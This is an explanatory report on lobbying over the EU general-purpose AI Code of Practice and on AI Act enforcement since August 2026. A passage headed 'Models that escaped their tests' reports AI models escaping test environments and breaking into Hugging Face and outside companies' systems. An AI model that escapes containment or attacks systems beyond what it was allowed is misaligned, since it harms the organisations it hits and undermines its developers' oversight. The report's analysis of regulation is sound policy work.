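The comparison of the drafts has some mistakes. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that a ban on copyright-infringing uses had become a duty to make "reasonable efforts". The ban and the duty were separate measures, and the ban kept nearly the same wording. The groups also wrote that "prohibitions became suggestions", without mentioning that the same draft required more external assessment and set deadlines for reporting serious incidents. They published ten weeks before the final text, in which the Chairs reversed some of the changes.

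### Access to the Chairs

Providers had their own workshops with the Chairs. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, 15 of the invited companies, nearly half, were American, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Audiovisual Observatory dates one of these workshops to 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft. That draft contained the broadest external testing requirement of any draft, so early access evidently did not get the companies everything they wanted.

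The other 350 or so organisations took part in working-group meetings and crowded plenary sessions. They had to submit questions in advance on an online platform. Other participants voted on the questions, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves or write comments during a meeting. Some deadlines for requesting a speaking slot passed before participants had seen the document to be discussed. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants but did not get one, so she wrote down the names on her screen to look for allies.

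Civil society groups had one workshop of their own, after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19 recalled that the organisers told them only minor changes were still possible. The Chairs later made a larger change, which made it harder for providers to ignore risks to fundamental rights, but it is unclear whether the workshop contributed to it.

Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, told Kroet that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone had used "the same channels". The second claim is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which announced "dedicated workshops" for providers and member states. The Commission also said that participants could comment in meetings or in writing within two weeks. Everyone could comment in writing, but a workshop also lets a company correct a Chair's misunderstanding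 on the spot or suggest a compromise, which is not possible in a survey.

The arguments for giving providers this access are that they know the technology best, only they can sign the Code, and the AI Act gives them a larger role than other groups. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain said the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Office had also included civil society, which the Act did not require. The AI Office could have kept this compromise and still given every participant the minutes of the provider workshops. According to the watchdogs' sources, participants never received them, despite a commitment to share them.

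### Outnumbered developers

Google had made the opposite complaint in January 2025, that other stakeholders outnumbered developers. The trade association CCIA Europe put providers at 5 percent of participants in *European AI Roundtable Tackles Challenges in Drafting GPAI Code of Practice* (2024). A few weeks later, CCIA's blog, the Disruptive Competition Project, gave 4 percent in *AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*. Haeck reports that CCIA repeated the 5 percent figure to answer the watchdogs.

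The percentage depends on who is counted. If 15 companies made up nearly half of the workshop list, the list had slightly more than 30 names, or about 8 percent of the nearly 400 organisations the AI Office had admitted. *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, an article by Laura Caroli for the Washington think tank CSIS, puts industry at roughly 20 percent, but that figure includes companies that build products on other firms' models.

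Developers were a small minority by any of these counts, but this mattered less than it would have in a vote, because the Chairs decided what to write and did not need a majority or a consensus. In such a process, a few long conversations with the Chairs can influence the text more than many written comments.

Alexander Peukert, one of the Chairs, has disclosed his meetings on the copyright measures in Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert*, which leaves out the plenaries and workshops that the Commission hosted. Between the second and third drafts, he discussed the text with OpenAI, Adobe, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and the image generator Midjourney. He also discussed it with the picture agency Getty Images, the German news agency dpa, a society of copyright scholars and the Open Future Foundation, which campaigns for open access to knowledge. After the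 third draft, he met music and scientific publishers as well as more AI companies.

Rightsholders could also get private meetings on copyright, but developers had more of them in the weeks when the dataset checks became weaker. The list does not show what anyone asked for, or who had access to the Chairs who wrote the safety measures.

### The consultants

The AI Office hired three organisations to support the drafting: the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Corporate Europe Observatory found that all three had commercial ties to providers:

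- Microsoft chose Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant. It gave Wavestone a partner award at the end of 2024, when the consultancy was already working on the Code.
- Accenture, which calls itself "a key partner" of companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, bought Intellera in April 2024.
- CEPS had Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business among its corporate members, who pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year.

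According to insiders, the consultants prepared meetings, collected questions, and reviewed or summarised written comments. They could most plausibly have affected the text through the summaries. The Chairs had little time to read the submissions on the first draft, so they may have relied heavily on any summary they received. But the investigators did not find a slanted summary. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom they consulted, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though they could be politically problematic.

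The two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that the groups based their complaint on the Commission's tender, which ruled out conflicting interests that could harm the work. In a 2020 case, the Ombudsman had warned against giving policy contracts to firms with a stake in the market concerned. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* describes three ongoing inquiries related to AI, none about the consultants.

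Industry also had doubts about outsourcing. At CCIA Europe's event in October 2024, the lawyer Yann Padova warned the AI Office not to hand any of its core responsibilities to external consultants.

### Signatures as leverage

Access gives companies a chance to persuade, but the drafters also need a reason to listen. Paul Nemitz, who had retired from the Commission earlier in 2025, and Amin Oueslati, who works on AI policy at the non-profit The Future Society, described such a reason in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025). Ten days before the final text appeared, they wrote that some people in the EU had made signatures from large American companies "the currency of the Code's success". A company could then demand changes by threatening not to sign.

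Nemitz and Oueslati advised the Commission to resist. If companies refused to sign, it could use the powers it had at the time to give the Code general validity or to write its own rules, and the companies would have to comply with the AI Act anyway. They also expected the objections to fade once the rules were in place. They wrote that Google had once claimed it could not handle requests under the right to be forgotten, but now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year.

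People who disagreed about how much influence the companies should have agreed that it came from the need to get them to sign the Code. A civil society representative told the watchdogs that the drafters did not want to give companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign". Caroli warned in her CSIS article that a Code written "against" industry would become a "void and purposeless exercise".

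Meta is a poor example of this leverage, although Nemitz and Oueslati used it as one. Meta rejected the second draft in February and never signed the code. A company that seems certain to refuse has less to offer the drafters than one that is still deciding, as Google was until the end of July.

Nemitz and Oueslati also wrote that leading American companies had exclusive access to the latest version of the text, but gave no source. Members of the European Parliament repeated the allegation in July, also without direct evidence. Peukert's list shows that he discussed the final version with the German, Italian and Finnish governments in late June, two weeks before publication. It includes no meeting with a provider about that version, but the AI Office could have shown companies the text without him.

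### What would show influence

Four kinds of evidence would help to connect a change with lobbying:

- A company asked for the change before the Chairs made it. This is necessary but proves little, because someone had probably asked for almost any change the Chairs could make.
- The new text follows the request closely, ideally in distinctive wording or in a detail the Chairs were unlikely to think of themselves.
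- No group with different interests asked for the same thing.
- The Chairs had no good legal reason to make the change anyway.

Even a change with all four would not prove that a company had put improper pressure on anyone. The Chairs may simply have found the company's argument convincing, which is partly what consultations are for. In the third draft, they named the "expertise and experience of providers" among what had informed their work.

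| Change | Earlier request from industry | Match with the request | Requests from other groups | Independent legal reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination leaves the mandatory list, March 2025 | Very likely | Close | Rights groups wanted the opposite | Yes, but it already existed in December |
| Weaker dataset checks, March 2025 | Yes | Partial | Rightsholders wanted stricter rules | Disputed |
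| No dataset checks, July 2025 | Yes | Close | All groups criticised the March version | Disputed |
| Less external evaluation, December 2024 | Yes | Partial | Safety groups wanted the opposite | Yes |
| Less external evaluation, July 2025 | Yes | Partial | Interface wanted the opposite | Yes |

### Discrimination

Corporate Europe Observatory reported that Google and Microsoft had both asked, in identical wording, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk. The Chairs then moved it to the optional group. The report does not date the two companies' papers, but they objected to the second draft, so they were probably written before the third. Microsoft's two-page paper of 10 February has no request about the risk list, so its request must come from a different document.

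The identical wording is good evidence that the two companies coordinated or copied from a common source, such as a trade association's draft, but weaker evidence that they influenced the Chairs. The phrase the watchdogs quoted was almost the same as the Chairs' own name for the risk, and the Chairs didn't need the companies' wording to make the change, since they only had to move an item from one list to another.

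The Act's definition of systemic risk also gave the Chairs a legal reason for the change. But that definition had not changed since December, when they put discrimination on the mandatory list, so they must have come to read it differently, either because the companies or the AI Office's lawyers persuaded them or because they reconsidered it themselves. Of the three subjects, this one best supports the watchdogs' case, but it does not prove it.

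Anyone who credits Google and Microsoft with the change in March should probably also credit the companies' opponents with its partial reversal in July. The Chairs made that reversal after protests from the politicians who had negotiated the Act and from civil society groups. As in March, the change followed a request and partly matched it, and there was also a legal reason for it.

### Dataset checks

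In papers seen by the watchdogs, Google and Microsoft complained that the copyright measures would "reverse the burden of proof". CCIA had already asked the Chairs, in a blog post after the first draft, to remove every copyright measure that went beyond existing law. In March, the Chairs reduced the checks on purchased datasets, so that developers only had to make reasonable efforts to find out whether a crawler had obeyed robots.txt.

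Google's February request for "reasonable efforts" is weak evidence that lobbying changed the text, because the second draft already used similar words. The Chairs' decision to drop the checks most likely to uncover pirated books is stronger evidence. They replaced those checks with a question about robots.txt, which none of the companies' short February papers had proposed. This suggests that the Chairs were looking for a compromise of their own.

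The July deletion exactly matches Microsoft's February request. COMMUNIA reports that the Chair explained it by saying every group had criticised the measure. That only partly explains the deletion, because a publisher who thinks a check is useless wants something different in its place from a developer who thinks it is a burden. The Chairs could have answered the publishers by restoring the December version. They chose the solution the developers preferred, perhaps because it was also the quickest way to end the argument.

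### External evaluation

The December 2024 change has the strongest evidence that lobbying caused it, because the Chairs recorded the providers' objections in the draft itself and explained how they had responded to them.

The companies' allies had made the request well before that. At the CCIA event in October, before the first draft, Padova objected to third-party audits that the AI Office had mentioned in its consultations. After the draft appeared, the Disruptive Competition Project argued that providers should decide whether to involve outsiders. Caroli called the result probably the "most notable pro-industry change" in the second draft. She added that safety organisations still wanted mandatory assessment, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed with them.

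However, the companies did not get what they had asked for. On the day the second draft appeared, CCIA Europe's *EU’s GPAI Code* (2024) still complained of "mandatory third-party assessment" and said the draft fell short of the first in critical areas. In March, after two more months of such complaints, the Chairs required external assessment of more risks, which they would probably not have done if they had been giving in to the companies on external assessment.

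They narrowed the requirement again in July, after Microsoft, eco and several other associations had objected. But the March version used scarce assessors poorly, which was a good practical reason for the change, and external assessment remained the default.

### Explanations other than lobbying

Legal advice explains much of the change between drafts. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* (Kutterer and Karathanasis, 2025) reported, four days before the third draft appeared, that the Chairs had delayed it to take account of feedback and make it "legally robust". A legal review can make a text stricter as well as softer. Freshfields' *The final general-purpose AI code of practice* notes that the final transparency chapter uses more cautious language, while the copyright chapter replaces "best efforts" with firmer commitments. Lobbying by developers alone would not have made the copyright chapter firmer.

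But the legal review was not independent of the lobbying. Companies had argued for months that the drafts went beyond the Act, and the Chairs and the AI Office's lawyers knew from these complaints which passages to check.

The Commission was also trying to simplify EU rules. In EuroISPA's *Putting Simplification into Action* (2025), a group of industry associations tied its demands on the Code to the Commission's new plan for AI, which had simplification as one of its five pillars. A wish for a simpler text explains the merged Commitments and the missing performance indicators fairly well, but not the change on discrimination, because moving a risk from one list to another does not simplify the text.

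The Commission's broader turn to competitiveness is harder to separate from lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that the companies had crafted their message to suit the new political focus. The Commission's priorities made its officials more receptive to the companies' complaints about burdens, and neither the priorities nor the complaints would necessarily have changed the text alone. The US government's letter of late April may have added to the pressure, but it came too late to affect the third draft.

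Feedback from other groups accounts for some important changes that developers did not want. The final Code's duty to respect more kinds of rights reservation followed demands from rightsholders and COMMUNIA. Caroli found similar changes in the second draft. The Chairs replaced an annual review of each provider's safety framework with a six-monthly one and asked for much more information about training data. The same draft also limited external assessment, as the providers wanted. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that some people praised the process as inclusive but thought its speed and technical difficulty kept participants out. These barriers favour companies with large policy teams, even if nobody intends them to.

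### Research since the Code was published

Later publications mostly agree that industry had considerable influence, but several of them rely on the same few sources. In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief for the European Policy Centre, Torchio and Goodger (2025) found "significant concessions", particularly in the last few months. They cite the watchdogs' report on access and thank experts from Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute, two organisations whose staff the watchdogs had interviewed. They also wrongly state that the final copyright measures cover third-party datasets. Despite their criticism, they thought the Commission had "for the most part, skilfully managed" the process.

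Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) wrote in *Regulating AI Agents* that industry participation shaped the Code "to a significant extent". For the allegation of privileged access, they cite the article by Nemitz and Oueslati. Since Oueslati co-wrote both and the paper relies on that article, it adds no independent evidence for the allegation.

In a peer-reviewed study published in August 2026, Alvaro Oleart and Alejandro Flores Moleón compared the Code with the AI Act and the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, according to CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech*. They concluded that large companies are becoming "co-stewards" of the rules that apply to them. They attribute the companies' influence largely to the expertise and computing infrastructure that public authorities depend on. Companies could have this influence without sending any lobbying papers, and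 a comparison of finished documents cannot show who caused a change between two drafts.

The minutes of the provider workshops and the Chairs' recollections would be much better evidence. The Chairs signed confidentiality declarations, and until July 2030 they need the AI Office's written approval to disclose details of the drafting.

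## Since August 2025: the disputed provisions in force

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Three weeks later, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. In early December 2026, it was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both signed the Code. Because enforcement began only four months ago, there is more evidence about the AI Office's requests than about companies' conduct.

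### The first requests for information

The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models, order companies to correct faults and fine them, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, published by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Fines can reach 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered, as Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts only in 2027, according to PYMNTS's *EU Publishes Final AI Code of Practice to Guide Compliance*.

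The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. He describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules.

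The question about external evaluators matters because Article 55 does not mention them and Microsoft had wanted to make their involvement optional. The question does not require external evaluation, and a provider could still answer that its own staff had done the work well enough. But having to explain this to its regulator gives a company a good reason to find an outside evaluator next time. Unless the Commission or the companies publish the replies, outsiders cannot tell how many models were externally evaluated or how thoroughly.

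### Models that escaped their tests

The companies under the closest scrutiny have signed the Code. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three outside organisations during tests. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, according to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

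These incidents weaken the argument eight trade associations made in April 2025 that loss of control was only a theoretical risk. The Gemini case may have been a misunderstanding, since the model apparently treated the companies' systems as part of the test. Even so, the developers had not intended their models to attack real organisations, so the Chairs' decision to keep this risk on the list looks well justified.

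OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews). Bloomberg then reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

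It is unclear whether the AI Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told reporters that this puts the incidents outside the Commission's authority. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The lawyers' objection is a new version of the scope argument, and it is stronger than most of the complaints companies made about the drafts. A code can fill in details that Article 55 leaves open, but it cannot bring an exempt activity back under the Act. A company would find it much harder to rely on the exemption if it was testing a model it had already released, or if the cause was poor security around such a model.

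Microsoft's objection to early assessments also looks weaker now. The early forecast for each model, which Samwald and colleagues dropped from the final text, would have given the AI Office a reason to ask how the company planned to contain a model with strong hacking abilities, though it might not have prevented the attacks.

### Reporting the incidents

高 reports that Brando Benifei, who negotiated the Act for Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

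Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable under the AI Act, but that future incidents may not be. One reason is that the Act defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to. If a model escapes from a test and the developer stops it before it damages anything, the event is probably only a near miss. In March 2025, the Chairs dropped the encouragement to report near misses, so the AI Office could now lose an early warning.

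### Meta and other companies that did not sign

Meta rejected the Code, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act. Mätzler writes that the AI Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If he is right, the Office uses the Code to judge even companies that rejected it. But this is one lawyer's reading of the requests, and the Commission officially asks only for adequate alternatives.

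Euractiv asked Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, and none replied immediately. Its report therefore does not establish whether Meta received a request or what Meta has told the AI Office about its compliance.

The Commission wrote to more than 30 companies, and only 21 had signed all three chapters by September, so some companies that did not sign the copyright chapter must have received questions about copyright. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. She also said that some providers of advanced models received no safety request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Both explanations suggest that the Commission chose companies based on how much they had cooperated. It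 had warned that companies outside the Code might face more requests, but these figures are too rough to show whether they did.

### OpenAI's account of its own practice

Two days before enforcement began, OpenAI described its work under the Code in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026). The company listed extensive testing before release, outside experts who try to find faults in its models, system cards (public documents on a model's tests and risks), and work with the American and British government institutes that test AI models.

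Much of this predates the Code. OpenAI has had its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it manages serious risks, since 2023, and says it has tested models and published system cards "for years". The clearest addition is a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its safety and security practices fit the Code and other new legal requirements. Complying with the safety chapter therefore seems to have partly meant documenting and extending what OpenAI already did. That counts against the claim that such measures were unworkable, at least for a company of this size. It is also a reason not to credit the Code with every safeguard a signatory describes.

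The account is too general to settle the dispute over external evaluation. OpenAI does not specify which models outsiders tested, how long they had, or whether they received versions without safeguards. It also does not say whether these experts were financially independent of the company, as the Code requires of external evaluators. Experts whom OpenAI pays to look for faults may not meet that condition, even if their work is excellent.

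OpenAI also does not mention copyright in the account, although it signed that chapter too. The account therefore does not explain how the company treats rights reservations or complaints from authors, though the omission is not evidence of a breach. More detailed evidence on external evaluation would be in the Model Reports that signatories send to the AI Office, but the public sees at most summaries of these.

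### Copyright complaints

Rightsholders can now complain to the AI Office as well as to model providers. The office has opened separate channels for the public, for companies that build on general-purpose models, and for whistleblowers. Companies that build on a model can use their channel to report problems with the provider's documentation, copyright policy or cybersecurity, according to 高.

The public channel could help the author whose pirated book was in a purchased dataset, because she can argue to the AI Office that the developer's policy falls short of Article 53 itself, not just the Code. She would still have to find out that her book was in the dataset, which is difficult when developers publish little about their training data. It is unclear how many authors have used either route, or whether any complaint has led a company to change anything.

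### The predicted harms and evasions

Companies had warned that the Code would delay releases and expose trade secrets, and that there were too few qualified evaluators. Reports by Euractiv, Constantin and Stanciuc on the first requests mention no release delayed by the Code and no secret leaked from the AI Office. This is weak evidence that neither has happened, because a company may not explain why it released a model late in Europe, and the Office has only just begun to collect sensitive documents on a large scale.

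Soares reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a pause in AI development so that safety research could catch up, and that the leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. This makes it harder for these companies to argue that a few weeks of external evaluation is too long a delay, though they can still object to delays that achieve nothing, such as those caused by redundant tests.

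The most useful figure on the supply of evaluators would be the number of providers that searched for one and failed to appoint anybody. Providers have to justify this in their Model Reports, so the AI Office should be able to count them. The Office is also short of staff, and its unit for evaluating models had 36 people just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). It will therefore have to rely heavily on tests by providers and their external evaluators, which makes the quality of those tests more important.

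Critics of the softer text had predicted that companies would exploit its gaps. The best evidence of evasion so far concerns the training-data summary, which the Act itself requires. According to Euractiv, many developers published only sketchy summaries or none. This doesn't show that anyone has bought datasets to avoid the Code's rules on crawling, or called a riskier model "similarly safe" to avoid external evaluation. But if some companies neglect an explicit legal duty, the AI Office has good reason to check how they use the Code's exceptions.

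### The 2026 amendments

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify its digital laws. The summary in EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) lists no changes to the duties of general-purpose model providers. Two other changes affect the Code indirectly.

First, the Commission has lost its power to give a code general validity, so it can no longer extend the Code to Meta and other non-signatories in this way.

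The second change is a delay to the rules for high-risk AI systems. Most of these would have applied from August 2026, but the rules for stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, now start on 2 December 2027. The Chairs had relied partly on these rules when they took discrimination off the mandatory risk list. A model's provider may conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk, and the company selling the recruitment software will not have the Act's high-risk duties until December 2027. Data protection and equality law still apply, but the delay weakens the Chairs' argument.

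The amendments also gave the Commission sole supervision of many systems that a company builds on its own model, and of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. On 12 October 2026, it published a draft procedure for investigating such systems. The draft covers access to evidence, protection of business secrets and time limits for fines (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). It does not apply to the legal duties for models that the Code covers. However, the AI Office can now examine a chatbot and its underlying model together, so developers gain less from having kept finished products largely out of the Code.

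Corporate Europe Observatory and its German partner, LobbyControl, attribute much of the package to lobbying. Their report *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) compares the Commission's proposals with papers from technology companies and their associations, and describes the Trump administration as supporting the campaign. The groups put the digital industry's yearly spending on EU lobbying at €151 million, up from €113 million in 2023.

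Those figures show that the industry had the means to lobby, but not that it asked for either of the two changes that affect the Code. Meta benefits from the end of general validity, but that does not prove Meta requested it. A paper from Meta or the US government proposing that amendment would be much better evidence. Thousands of European companies also benefited from the delay for high-risk systems and had their own reasons to want it.

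### The White House pledge

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a pledge at the White House to keep their AI under control. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) points out that the pledge has no legal force, whereas the same companies can face fines in the EU.

The Code is also voluntary, but a developer that leaves it must still comply with the AI Act, whereas no comparable law backs the pledge. In 2025, the US government complained that parts of the Code were not in the AI Act. That objection cannot apply to its own pledge because there is no such law for the pledge to go beyond.
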